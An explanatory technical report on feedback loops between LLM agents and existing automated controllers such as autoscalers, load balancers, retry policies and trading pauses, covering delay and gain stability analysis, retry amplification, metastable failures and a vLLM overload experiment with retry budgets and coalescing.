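# Feedback loops between LLM agents and existing automated controllers

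## What agents and automated controllers are, and how they form loops

Software services and financial markets depend on automated controllers, which are rules that measure a system and change it to keep a quantity near a target. For example, one controller adds servers when a website gets busy, and another halts trading in a stock whose price is moving too fast. LLM agents now act on the same systems. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, repeatedly reads a situation, chooses an action and sees the result. Some agents send requests to services that controllers regulate. Others change a controller's settings, do its work in its place, or trade against it.

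An agent and a controller form a feedback loop when each responds to what the other does. More generally, a feedback loop exists when an action changes the measurements used to choose the next action. A loop may settle, swing back and forth around its target, or move further and further from it. The outcome depends mainly on how strongly each side responds and with how much delay.

### The agent

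People use the word "agent" for many kinds of program. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, quotes Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, who distinguish agents from workflows. Programmers fix in advance how a workflow calls its models, whereas in an agent the model directs the process and chooses which tools to use. A tool is a function that the program lets the model call, for example to run a command, look up a server's error rate or place an order.

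In each turn of an agent, ordinary code gathers a text description of the situation and sends it to the model. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs. Code then runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model never acts on the outside system directly. For this reason, every action in *ORACL* (2026), a research system in which an LLM sets the capacity of a group of small services, goes through a separate execution interface.

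### The control loop

Kubernetes is a widely used system that runs programs across many machines, and its documentation page *Controllers* explains control loops with a room thermostat. The temperature set on the dial is the target. A thermometer provides the measurement, the thermostat decides by comparing the two, and it acts by switching the radiator on or off. The room adds a delay, which is the time between a change in the system and the effect of the response to it. The radiator takes several minutes to warm the air and keeps giving off heat after it is switched off. The control interval is the time between successive decisions, which is one minute for a thermostat that checks the temperature once a minute.

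The thermostat works by negative feedback, which opposes a deviation: it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Positive feedback, which isn't necessarily good, enlarges a deviation. If the thermostat is wired backwards, so that warmth turns the heater on, a room slightly above its target gets hotter, and the extra heat keeps the heater running. Negative feedback doesn't guarantee a steady temperature, because a late correction can push the room past its target.

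The Kubernetes page also mentions a second controller in the same room, a frost heater that comes on when the air gets very cold. Neither device has information about the other, yet each responds to a temperature that the other has changed. An agent and a controller can affect each other in the same way, through a shared measurement, without exchanging messages.

### Controllers in services and markets

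An autoscaler adds or removes computing capacity as measured load changes. The Kubernetes autoscaler described in *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* checks a service's resource use every 15 seconds by default, then changes the number of running copies. New capacity can take much longer to arrive. Services that run language models take tens of seconds to minutes to start from zero, because machines must first load many gigabytes of model data, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026).

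A load balancer divides incoming requests among several servers. Under the "round-robin" rule, each server gets a request in turn; under "least connections", the next request goes to the server with the fewest open connections. Chauhan and Pendyala (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, point out that both rules keep sending traffic to a server that is running but returns errors on some requests. A scheduler decides which machine runs each piece of work, and in what order when there is more work than the machines can run at once.

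Two other controllers usually run on the side of the client, the program that sends the requests. A retry policy sets how many times the client repeats a failed request and how long it waits between attempts. Retries usually help, as the engineer Lorin Hochstein writes in Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026), but they add load, which is harmful when overload caused the failure. A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service for a time and then tests whether it has recovered. During the pause, the client gets an immediate failure instead of a long wait, and the service gets fewer requests.

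In markets, a trading algorithm places buy and sell orders by a rule that uses prices and other data. For example, it might sell after a price falls by a certain amount. Its orders move the price that it and its competitors respond to next, and these reactions can cascade, as they did in the flash crash of 2010. An exchange automatically halts trading when a price moves too far too fast, which is called a trading pause. In the United States, the Limit Up-Limit Down rule for single stocks sets a band around a stock's recent average price and stops trading for some minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band.

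Some of these rules resemble a thermostat only loosely. A retry policy has no target setting, and many trading algorithms have no target price to maintain. They still count as controllers here because each acts on a measurement that its own earlier action helped to produce.

### Four positions for an agent

An agent that only uses a service is a client that adds load to it. A coding agent on GitHub uploads a change, waits for the automatic tests, reads the results and uploads another change. If an autoscaler adds machines, the tests finish sooner and the agent can send its next change earlier, which uses up some of the new capacity. 宇航猿 (2026), in *GitHub，被AI 打穿了*, blames agents for a jump in uploads from about 1 billion in 2025 to 275 million in one week of 2026. By August, GitHub was reporting that uploads had doubled again in four months, according to Campbell (2026), in *GitHub says commits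 have doubled in the last four months*. These totals include people's uploads, so they are good evidence that load is growing but weaker evidence of how much of it agents cause.

An agent can also replace a controller. Chauhan and Pendyala let an LLM take over routing decisions in HAProxy, a common load balancer, on a test bench with deliberately faulty servers. Every 10 seconds the model received each server's error rate and number of active connections, and it could lower a server's share of the traffic or remove the server from use. A guardrail, a fixed check outside the model that limits or rejects its proposed actions, allowed at most one removal per interval. This forms a loop because removing a server shifts its traffic to the others, and the model's next reading includes the result.

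An agent in the supervisor's position changes a controller's settings and leaves the moment-to-moment work to the controller. Li, Lomonaco and Vaccarella (2026), in *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources*, tested such a design on a simulator. Their model turns a written instruction, such as a cap on the data sent to the cloud, into a few settings, including how long before an expected burst of work the autoscaler should start extra capacity. A validator checks the settings, and the conventional controller then uses them to act every second until someone issues a new instruction or declares that conditions have changed. Other designs change the controller itself. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes Autopoiesis, a system in which an LLM rewrites the scheduling rules as the workload shifts.

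Supervisors do not always close a loop, however. *Smart Adaptive Computing Across the Continuum* (2026) classifies six published systems that use LLMs to manage resources. In only two do the agents receive structured feedback after they act. Two others give the model no feedback from the environment, and the remaining two give it only signals from the platform. A model that issues settings but receives no feedback on their effects is not part of a loop, although the controller it adjusts still has its own.

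In the last position, the agent is a trader whose orders move the price that others read. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three LLMs a fake news headline about a stock, and all three sold their whole holding. In a simulated market, hundreds of agents that decided the same way drove the price down, and a lower price gives any trend-following program a reason to sell. The retail broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, though that figure doesn't measure how often the accounts trade or how much money they hold.

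An agent that manages the cluster where its own model runs supervises the autoscaler and also adds to the load the autoscaler measures.

### What differs from older automation

*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) traces self-managing software back two decades, to a proposal for systems that would monitor themselves, analyze what they found, plan a response and carry it out. Early versions used rules that programmers wrote and coped poorly with situations the rules did not cover. An LLM can propose a response to such situations, but it also changes the loop in several ways that affect its stability.

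The most obvious difference is speed. A conventional controller can compute its decision in milliseconds, while a model may need seconds, and an agent that calls several tools before it acts may need minutes. Li and colleagues note that the whole loop can't respond faster than the model answers, which is why they keep the model out of the fast loop. How much this matters depends on the controller. Ten seconds is not unusual compared with an autoscaler that checks every 15 seconds, but it is very slow compared with a trading algorithm that acts in milliseconds. Response time can also vary with the model's settings. When Chauhan and Pendyala switched on step-by-step reasoning, the typical interval between decisions grew from 10 seconds to 12, and one model at its highest reasoning effort needed 18.

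Decisions also vary between runs. A language model samples its output from many possible continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. *SAIR* (2026), an autoscaler that uses an LLM, runs its models at a temperature of 1.0, so the same readings can lead to different actions. Its guardrail limits the effect by allowing a change of at most two copies of a service per step. A lower temperature reduces the variation, but the agent's decisions still depend on more than the current readings. SAIR's prompt also includes 5 to 15 past episodes, so the prompt can differ between two days with identical readings.

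Agents also differ from ordinary autoscalers in that they can read text. An autoscaler takes in numbers such as processor use, while an agent may also take in news, error messages, logs and written goals. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a maintainer could ask for three copies of a service or just a faster response, and the model had to work out what the second request required. Reading text makes an agent more flexible, but it also gives disturbances another way to enter the system. The fake headline in Wang and Saxena's experiment would not have directly affected an algorithm that reads only prices, although that algorithm would have reacted once the agents began to sell.

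Finally, many agents may use the same model. Wang and Saxena observe that builders of trading agents copy a few published designs with the same models and news feeds, so a single shock reaches many agents at once. Older automation has this problem too, since a million copies of an app share one retry policy. But when the common behavior comes from a shared model, it can be hard to find in advance because it isn't written in the code. Separate companies may write different programs and still get the same decision because those programs use the same model.

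### Model decisions and the code around the model

An agent contains a lot of ordinary code, which can form feedback loops without the model. Suppose an agent asks a service to run a test and the request fails. The program may report the failure to the model, which then chooses to run the test again. Alternatively, a networking library inside the program may repeat the request automatically, without informing the model of the first attempt. The service receives a second request either way, but the model's choice closes the loop only in the first case. The library's retry would close the loop even if the agent used a different model or no model at all.

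The outage that GitHub (2026) reported on August 17, 2026 includes a production example of a loop closed by code. Slow replies triggered a retry bug in VS Code, a code editor, and traffic to the service that issues access tokens for the coding assistant Copilot rose about tenfold. GitHub attributes the extra requests to the editor's retry behavior and mentions no decision by a model. An AI product's involvement in an incident is therefore weak evidence that a model caused it. To show that a model did, an investigator needs a record of what the model returned between requests.

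The code and the model can both retry the same failing call, which multiplies the requests. If the code tries each tool call three times before reporting a failure, and the model calls the tool four times before giving up, the service receives twelve requests. An engineer can limit the code's retries by changing one number and verify the change with an ordinary test. The model's retries are harder to predict because they may differ from run to run. Measuring them requires repeated trials, and a firm limit requires a guardrail outside the model that counts requests.

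## Delay, gain and oscillation

When an agent's code and its model both retry a failed call, the requests multiply. Corrections add up if an agent and a controller both act on the same measurement, so together they can overshoot the target even if each works well alone. Whether the overshoot fades or grows depends on delay and on gain, which is the size of the correction per unit of measured deviation. A controller that adds six servers when ten are missing has a gain of 0.6.

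*Feedback Control of Computing Systems* (Hellerstein, Diao and colleagues, 2004), a textbook that applies control theory to software, warns that improvised automation often swings violently or reacts too slowly when load changes. It also notes that many schemes for managing computing resources ignored how delays affect stability. In one example, a controller keeps a web server's processors about 66% busy by changing the number of connections the server accepts. Raising that number has no effect until more users arrive, and lowering it disconnects nobody until existing sessions time out. The controller therefore has to choose its next change before the last one has fully taken effect.

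### Why a correcting loop can oscillate

Let x(t) be the number of servers that a service is short of at step t, where a step is one control interval. A negative x means that the service has too many. The simplest correcting loop with a delay is

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

where k is the gain and d is the delay in steps. With d = 0, the correction uses the current reading and takes full effect by the next step. With d = 1, it uses a reading that is one step old. The formula is the same whether the measurement arrives late or the new servers do.

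Suppose a controller has a gain of 0.6 and a delay of one step, and a jump in load at step 0 leaves the service ten servers short. The first correction uses the reading from before the jump, so it adds no servers. The second adds six, leaving a shortfall of four. The third still uses the old reading of ten, so it adds six more, leaving the service with two too many. Oscillation, meaning repeated swings around the target, starts this way even though each correction was reasonable for the reading it used.

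| Step | Gain 0.6, delay 1 | Gain 1.2, delay 1 | Gain 1.2, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −14.0 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −4.4 | −11.6 | 0.0 |
| 5 | −3.2 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| 6 | −0.6 | 19.1 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 12.9 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 1.7 | −10.1 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −25.5 | 0.0 |
| 10 | −0.1 | −13.4 | 0.0 |

With a delay of one step, the swings die out at a gain of 0.6 and grow at 1.2. Without the delay, a gain of 1.2 does not cause growing swings.

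Substituting x(t) = λ^t, in which every step multiplies the deviation by λ, shows where growth begins. For d = 1, this gives λ² − λ + k = 0, so λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4k))/2. For gains up to 0.25, both solutions are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the deviation shrinks without swinging. Above 0.25, the solutions are complex, so the deviation swings, and each step multiplies the size of the swing by √k. The swings therefore shrink when k is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. The deviation dies out fastest at a gain of 0.25. Raising the gain further makes the first correction larger but slows the recovery.

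*The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0* (Matsunaga, 1999) gives the stability condition for any delay, crediting Levin and May (1976) and Kuruklis (1994). Every deviation eventually dies out, so the loop is stable, exactly when k lies between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a one-step delay and about 0.62 with a two-step delay. Matsunaga proves this by following the solutions for λ as the gain rises from zero and finding the gain at which one first reaches size 1. At that gain the deviation repeats every 4d + 2 steps, or every six steps when d = 1. An engineer who sees steady swings in a log can use their period to estimate the delay.

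Delays in real services also change. Vivcharyk's *Kubernetes Through Control Theory Glasses* says a new copy of a program takes about two seconds to start if the machine already has the program's files, and two to five minutes if the cloud provider must first supply a new machine. For a controller that acts every 15 seconds, a four-minute wait is 16 steps, and the upper limit on the gain falls to about 0.1. A gain that is safe while spare machines are available can make the loop unstable when they run out, which tends to happen when load is highest.

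### Two controllers with the same target

Suppose that an autoscaler and an LLM agent both watch the shortfall. Each responds to a reading that is one step old by adding 60% of the missing servers, and neither takes the other's action into account. Either one alone would follow the first column of the table, where the swings shrink by about 23% a step. Together they produce

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.6·x(t−1) − 0.6·x(t−1) = x(t) − 1.2·x(t−1)

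which is the second column. Since √1.2 is about 1.095, the swings grow by about 10% a step, and the peaks go from 10 to 14, 19 and 26. Neither program has a bug, and testing each one separately would not reveal the problem.

The limit applies to the total gain, so with a delay of one step, five identical controllers are stable only if each has a gain below 0.2. Unequal delays change the result, and the same two gains of 0.6 would be stable if the autoscaler had no delay and only the agent were one step behind.

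The simplest remedy is to lower the gains. At 0.3 each, the total is back to 0.6. But whoever sets the gains has to know about every controller that acts on the measurement, which is difficult when one team runs the autoscaler and another adds an agent later.

Another remedy is to count corrections already on the way. In the Beer Game, a classic training exercise, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order beer from the next in line, and a shipment usually takes two weeks to arrive. Many players overlook beer they have ordered but not yet received (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*), so they order it again. If the autoscaler and the agent each subtracted their own pending servers from the shortfall before acting, their swings would shrink by 23% a step, even if neither counted the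 other's pending servers.

### Restoring stability

Hysteresis means using different thresholds for acting and for undoing the action. Suppose a rule adds a server when processors are more than 70% busy and removes one when they are less than 60% busy. Four servers at 71% become five at 57%, so the rule removes the fifth server, use returns to 71% and the cycle starts again. Lowering the removal threshold to 50% ends the cycle, because the gap between the thresholds is then wider than the change that one server causes. However, the rule responds more slowly to real changes, because they have to cross a threshold before it acts, and an extra server sometimes runs for hours.

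Hysteresis prevents small, repeated reversals, but it doesn't weaken the response to a large deviation. If the autoscaler and the agent ignored any shortfall or surplus of two servers or fewer, a starting shortfall of ten would still lead to growing swings.

A rate limit caps how much a controller can change in one step. If the autoscaler and the agent can each add or remove at most one server per step, the shortfall of ten closes at step 6, compared with step 2 without the limit. The service then keeps swinging between two servers short and two over, because the total gain is still too high for small deviations. Adding hysteresis, so that neither controller responds to deviations of two or fewer, lets the service settle at its target. Long and colleagues found a similar cap effective when LLM agents played the Beer Game. They gave each agent a fixed budget, which prevented agents that had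 run out of stock from placing enormous orders. However, a cap also slows large corrections when the service needs them.

A cooldown is a pause after each action, long enough for the effect to appear in the measurements. If both controllers act together and then skip a step, the shortfall goes from 10 to −2 to 0.4 at two-step intervals. If they act on alternate steps instead, only one correction of 0.6 arrives at a time and the service follows the stable column of the table. When load changes just after an action, the controller must wait out the cooldown before it responds. The cooldown also has to cover the longest likely delay, so a pause that suits a five-minute start is far too long for a two-second one. To limit the wait, the Kubernetes autoscaler by default holds back reductions for five minutes but adds capacity at once. Vivcharyk's explanation for this choice is that an outage costs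 more than some idle machines.

Separation of timescales means the slower controller acts so rarely that the faster one settles between its actions. If the agent acts only every ten steps, the autoscaler has already turned the shortfall of 10 into a surplus of about 0.1, and the agent has almost nothing to correct. But the agent can't help with a surge that comes and goes within ten steps, and any mistake it makes lasts until its next decision unless the autoscaler can correct it.

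An agent this slow is more useful as a supervisor. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of LLMs in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) recommend that the agent send new settings every few seconds or minutes to a fast controller whose stability is known. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps its previous settings. Du and Chan argue that, with this arrangement, the deviation should stay within a bound that grows with the size of the model's errors and with the time between its decisions. They present this as a design template rather than a theorem and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

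The template relies on the fast loop tolerating errors in its settings. A supervisor that raises the autoscaler's gain from 0.6 to 1.2 makes the fast loop unstable by itself, so a guardrail should restrict the gains the supervisor can choose. Slow feedback prolongs the effect of a bad setting. In Li and colleagues' design, the model's feedback is the measured outcome of a whole run, so a poor configuration can affect every step of that run before the model receives any evidence against it.

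### When the feedback is positive

With positive feedback the sign in the formula changes, and x(t+1) = x(t) + k·x(t−d) is unstable for every gain above zero. With no delay, a deviation of 10 grows to 16, 25.6 and 41 in three steps at a gain of 0.6, but only to 13.3 after three steps at a gain of 0.1. Delay also slows the growth. At a gain of 0.6, one step of delay reduces it from 60% a step to about 42%. Shortening the delay therefore makes deviations grow faster in a positive feedback loop, although it makes a negative feedback loop easier to stabilize.

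Clients that retry against an overloaded service can form a loop in which failures cause more requests, which cause more failures. Cooldowns and rate limits slow the growth in requests, but it stops only when the loop reaches a limit, such as the number of clients, or when failures no longer cause new requests.

Positive feedback does not run away if each pass around the loop shrinks the deviation. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) tested this case with groups of six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents that forecast a price for 50 rounds. An average forecast one unit above the equilibrium price of 60 raised the actual price by 20/21 of a unit in the positive-feedback market and lowered it by the same amount in the negative-feedback market. If every agent forecast the last price, deviations would shrink by about 5% a round in both markets. In the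 experiment, prices settled quickly with some oscillation under negative feedback and more slowly under positive feedback. Human groups in earlier positive-feedback experiments often produced bubbles, because people who expect a rise to continue strengthen the loop. The experiment ran in March and April 2024, so its results are weak evidence about how current agents would forecast.

### What the linear model leaves out

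The formula assumes a controller with a fixed gain, which an LLM agent doesn't have. One reason is that its choices are partly random. Long and colleagues repeated the Beer Game with the same customer demand, and orders still differed from run to run. The differences grew over time and along the chain from retailer to factory. Among the older models they tested, total costs in identical runs varied by 13% to 46% of the average. Combining several sampled answers did not remove the problem, which suggests that it came from the models' way of ordering as well as the randomness of individual answers.

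In the linear model, random errors of a fixed size do not change the stability limit, but they keep the deviation fluctuating. With a delay of one step, the typical deviation is about 1.6 times the typical random error per step at a gain of 0.6, and about 8 times at a gain of 0.99, which is still stable. A loop that is barely stable can therefore look unstable in a log.

Many agents also choose from a short list of actions, such as adding one server, removing one or doing nothing. Near the point where the choice changes, a tiny difference in the reading changes the action, so the incremental gain is very high. Further away, a larger shortfall doesn't change the action, so the incremental gain is zero. Controllers that always make a full-size correction usually swing around their target, as many thermostats do.

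The gain can also change as the prompt fills with earlier readings and actions. An agent may misread that history when something else acts on the same measurement. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes groups of agents that try to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. Each agent learns only whether the group's total was too high or too low. With the model Qwen3, an agent's reasoning began to go back and forth when this feedback conflicted with its own search, because it did not recognize that the others' guesses had changed. An agent that shares a target with an autoscaler is in a similar position if it cannot see the autoscaler's actions.

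### Estimating a gain from recorded decisions

An engineer can estimate an agent's average gain from a log that records, for each decision, the deviation the agent saw and the change it requested. They can then fit a straight line to the changes plotted against the deviations. The slope of the line is the estimated gain, and the scatter around it shows how much the decisions vary for other reasons.

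*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) estimated the gain of groups of 2 to 17 players in the same kind of number game. The estimate used a version in which players learned after each round how far the total was from the hidden number. A group that removed the whole error each time would have a gain of 1. Human groups averaged 0.767 and LLM groups 1.386. Human players often kept their numbers unchanged as the total came close, while LLM agents kept changing theirs. In human groups of 10 or more, 19% of players held one number for a whole game.

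The game has no extra delay, so the linear model puts the limit at 2 and predicts that a group with a gain of 1.386 will succeed. Each error should reverse direction and shrink to 39% of the one before. The LLM groups often did much worse than this. With a plain prompt, groups of four or more Llama 3.3 agents used all 15 permitted rounds in every game. The average gain doesn't show the rounds in which a group reacted far more strongly, or the random changes that can spoil an almost correct total. One step of delay would lower the limit to 1. A group with the average human gain would remain stable, but at the average LLM gain the swings would grow by about 18% a step. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a description of current agents.

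In the same experiment, the gain also depended on the prompt's wording. In large groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents, the gain was 0.517 with a plain prompt and above 0.663 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Training can also change the gain. Maini and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its previous number more often. In many cases, groups that sometimes kept their numbers solved more games, and in fewer rounds, than groups that almost always or almost never kept them.

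A single slope can also combine different reactions. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted each agent's forecasts to the last price, the agent's own previous forecast and the latest change in price. This distinguishes an agent that responds to the level of a measurement from one that follows its trend. For an agent that manages servers, the log should record the requested change separately from the change that a guardrail allowed, since the guardrail can hide a high gain until someone loosens it. Replaying one recorded situation many times measures how much of the scatter is random. The gain estimate applies only to the model, prompt and range of deviations in the records, so an engineer who changes any of these needs to measure the gain again.

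## Retries that keep an overloaded service from recovering

The strength of the positive feedback between failures and retries depends on retry amplification, the factor by which retries multiply the original number of requests. This factor stays close to 1 while a service is healthy and reaches its maximum when every attempt fails, so normal operation gives little warning of how large it can become.

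### How retries multiply

A client that allows R retries makes at most R + 1 attempts per call. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the average number of attempts is

1 + p + p² + … + p^R

With up to three retries, a client makes an average of 1.01 attempts per call when 1% of attempts fail, 1.88 when half fail and 4 when all fail. Suppose users' calls arrive at 60% of a service's capacity. If every attempt fails, the service receives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times its capacity, even though users are making no more calls than before.

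Longer waits between attempts do not lower this total. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* recommends exponential backoff, which lengthens the wait after each failure, and jitter, which randomizes the wait so that clients don't all retry at the same moment. Both help with a short fault, since a later attempt may arrive after the fault has ended. In a long overload, older calls are making their second, third and fourth attempts while new calls make their first, so the service still gets four attempts for every new call.

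Retries also multiply across layers of software, as when an agent's code and its model both retry a call. With three layers that each make up to four attempts, the service at the bottom can receive 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests for one call. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* points out that this happens even when every layer uses backoff and jitter, because each layer manages its retries independently of the others.

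An agent can have four layers that retry failed work. The client library repeats a failed request, and OpenAI's Python library does so twice by default (Zhang and Wang 2026, *Cancellation Is Not Enough*). The agent framework may repeat the step that contained the request. The model may read the error message and call the tool again. The orchestrator, the program that starts agents and assigns their tasks, may restart the whole task, including the parts that had already succeeded. TinyFish, a company that runs thousands of browser sessions for web agents, describes a similar stack, in which session management adds its own retries and rate limits trigger further retries.

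Which layers retry depends on which service is failing. If the service that runs the model is failing, ordinary code makes all the retries, because the model produces no output until a call succeeds and so cannot choose to retry. If a tool is failing while the model still works, the model can also choose to retry the tool call, which adds another layer of retries.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

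A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after the event that triggered it has passed. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, overloads the service, and a sustaining effect, such as retries, keeps it overloaded. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the idea in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), using examples they had seen while operating large systems. They describe such failures as much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict.

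In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues developed the idea further and looked for real cases. In an example from their slides, a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600, requests start to time out, and retries double the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400 because requests are still timing out.

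A service like this has two stable states. If calls arrive at 0.6 of capacity and each can be retried three times, the load in the first state stays at 0.6 because no calls fail. In the second, every call is attempted four times, which raises the load to 2.4 times capacity and keeps the queue so long that every attempt times out. Small disturbances fade in either state, and only a large one moves the service from one to the other.

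The second state also depends on wasted work. When the wait in the queue is longer than the timeout, a server that takes requests in order of arrival works on requests that clients have already abandoned, so it can be fully busy without satisfying any calls. If it worked only on requests whose clients were still waiting, and finished each one before its deadline, it would satisfy calls faster than new ones arrived, and the backlog would shrink however often clients retried.

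Huang and colleagues give a load below which this cannot happen:

stable load = normal capacity / (w × v)

Here w is the largest factor by which the sustaining effect can multiply the load, and v is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. Retries raise w. A fall in capacity raises v, as happened at Twitter when long queues filled a service's memory and the program spent more time cleaning it up. If retries are the only effect, v is 1 and w is R + 1, so the stable load is a quarter of capacity with three retries and half with one. A service that allows one retry is therefore already vulnerable at 0.6 of capacity. With 64 attempts per call, the stable load is under 2% of capacity.

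Few operators would pay for that much idle capacity, and Huang and colleagues observe that companies knowingly run services in the vulnerable range because it is more efficient. A vulnerable service fails only if the trigger is strong enough and lasts long enough. Small differences in the trigger can decide the outcome, as Huang and colleagues showed with a MongoDB database that had three copies and handled about 6,200 requests a second. Clients waited three seconds and retried up to four times. Cutting the main server's processor capacity by 78% for ten seconds caused only a brief slowdown. After an 80% cut for ten seconds, the database never recovered during the 500-second run. Clients sent about 20,000 requests a second, and only about 600 succeeded. The database recovered when the same cut lasted nine seconds, or when the initial load was 30% lower.

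Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations in public incident reports and one internal Twitter case. These included at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported cases. The researchers relied on their own judgment where reports lacked detail. Companies also rarely publish reports on small incidents, so these figures are a better guide to severe outages than to how often services fail this way.

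Removing the trigger, which engineers often try first, does not end a metastable failure. They have to cut the load below the stable limit, or raise the limit by adding capacity or allowing fewer retries. In more than half of the incidents, they had to drop or throttle requests. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and emulated services to predict which conditions make a service vulnerable.

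### An experiment with a language model server

Agents depend on the servers that run their models, and overloading these servers does a lot of harm because each request takes so much computation. Zhang and Wang tested whether one such server could recover from a burst of calls. The server ran vLLM, a program that serves language models, on a single H100, a data-center graphics processor. vLLM processes the whole prompt and then generates the answer one token, or piece of text, at a time. The prompts averaged 12,000 tokens and the answers about 400.

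In the experiment, a simulated client timed out if it did not receive a complete answer within 120 seconds. With retries on, it resent the request after a random wait of 0.25 to 3 seconds, up to three times. A proxy relayed requests between the client and vLLM. If cancellation was on, the proxy closed its connection to vLLM when the client timed out, and vLLM stopped processing that attempt; otherwise, vLLM processed the attempt to the end.

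Calls first arrived at 0.6 of capacity, which was 2.78 calls a second for the main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The rate then rose to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds and returned to 0.6 for 12 minutes. This pulse left about 182 seconds of unfinished work (1.7 × 107), so a call arriving at the end of the pulse could not get an answer before its deadline. With 0.4 of its capacity free, the server would need about 455 seconds to clear the backlog.

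The table shows what share of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the pulse received a complete answer within 14 minutes. Zhang and Wang counted the service as recovered once it answered at least 98% of new calls on time for two consecutive minutes with almost no queue.

| Retries | Cancellation | Calls answered | Recovery after the pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72–75% | 480–540 seconds |
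| Off | On | 89–91% | 360 seconds |
| On | Off | 0% | None within 12 minutes |
| On | On | 13–15% | None within 12 minutes |

With retries on and cancellation off, vLLM completed work at 95% to 98% of its capacity but answered none of the new calls in time. Each call generated four requests, and clients had stopped waiting before vLLM finished them. Two other models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also recovered only with retries off. With both retries and cancellation on, they answered 28% to 38% of the calls.

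All three models recovered despite retries after a pulse of 1.5 times capacity, which left a backlog of about 54 seconds of work. After a pulse of 2 times capacity, which left about 107 seconds, two recovered and one did not. The collapse therefore seems to need a backlog close to or above the client's 120-second deadline, although each result comes from a single run.

### Why cancellation was not enough

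Cancelling abandoned requests to avoid wasted work sped up recovery when clients didn't retry. When clients did retry, vLLM completed less than 1% of the work it had the capacity to do, even though every cancellation that Zhang and Wang traced reached it within half a second of the client leaving.

The likely reason is the length of the queue. Attempts arrive at 2.4 times capacity, so the queue grows until each attempt waits about 120 seconds. It cannot grow much further, because clients then give up and cancellation removes their attempts. An attempt therefore reaches the front just before its client gives up. vLLM starts on the prompt but abandons it when the attempt is cancelled, and within three seconds the client sends the call to the back of the queue again.

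The measurements fit this explanation. At about 6.7 attempts a second (2.4 times 2.78 calls a second), a 120-second queue holds about 800 attempts, and the average measured queue was within 2% of the length this calculation gives for the actual arrival rate. When vLLM did start a retry, typically less than half a second remained before its deadline, but a call took about 4.5 seconds even on a lightly loaded server. Zhang and Wang describe the traces as consistent with such a loop, which falls short of proof. Their further test supports the explanation: service recovered when they limited the server to 100 requests and had the proxy send the newest waiting request first, but not when they kept the same limit and sent requests in order of arrival.

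At vLLM's default setting, 84% to 85% of the prompt tokens it computed were for attempts it later abandoned because the client had left. Slightly more than half of this work was already on the graphics processor when the cancellation arrived, and vLLM could not stop it. The work on one attempt did not help the next, because the only cached text a retry could reuse was the 2,000-token opening that all the prompts shared.

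Processing prompts in smaller pieces reduced the part that could not be stopped to about a quarter and raised the share of calls answered from 13–16% to 22–24%. The service still did not recover, because retries continued to reach the front of the queue just before their deadlines.

Part of the waste was also missing from vLLM's count of prompt tokens. The counter includes a prompt only when the first token of its answer appears, so at the default setting it left out about half of all the prompt tokens computed. In the last four minutes it left out 86% to 94%. An autoscaler that used this counter would have measured a fairly light load at the height of the overload. None of the experiment's controls used it, so the undercount did not cause the collapse.

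### Retry budgets and coalescing

Cancellation cuts short the work a retry creates, but the retry still adds some work. A retry budget limits retries to a share of the original calls. Zhang and Wang's proxy refused any retry that would push retries above 10% of first attempts over the past minute. This caps amplification at about 1.1, so a load of 0.6 rises to at most about 0.66. When it refused a retry, the proxy also sent the client an estimated wait, and the client abandoned the call if the wait exceeded 120 seconds.

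With coalescing, if vLLM is still processing the first attempt when a retry arrives, the proxy connects the client to that attempt's answer instead of creating new work. The time the call has already spent in the queue then counts toward the retry.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with retries on. Later calls are those that arrived at least two minutes after the pulse, and "eventually" means within 14 minutes. The last two rows come from a separate set of runs.

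| Control | Later calls answered within 120 seconds | Later calls answered eventually | Pulse calls answered eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | 78–82% | 82–85% | 51–54% |
| Coalescing | 83–90% | 100% | 100% |
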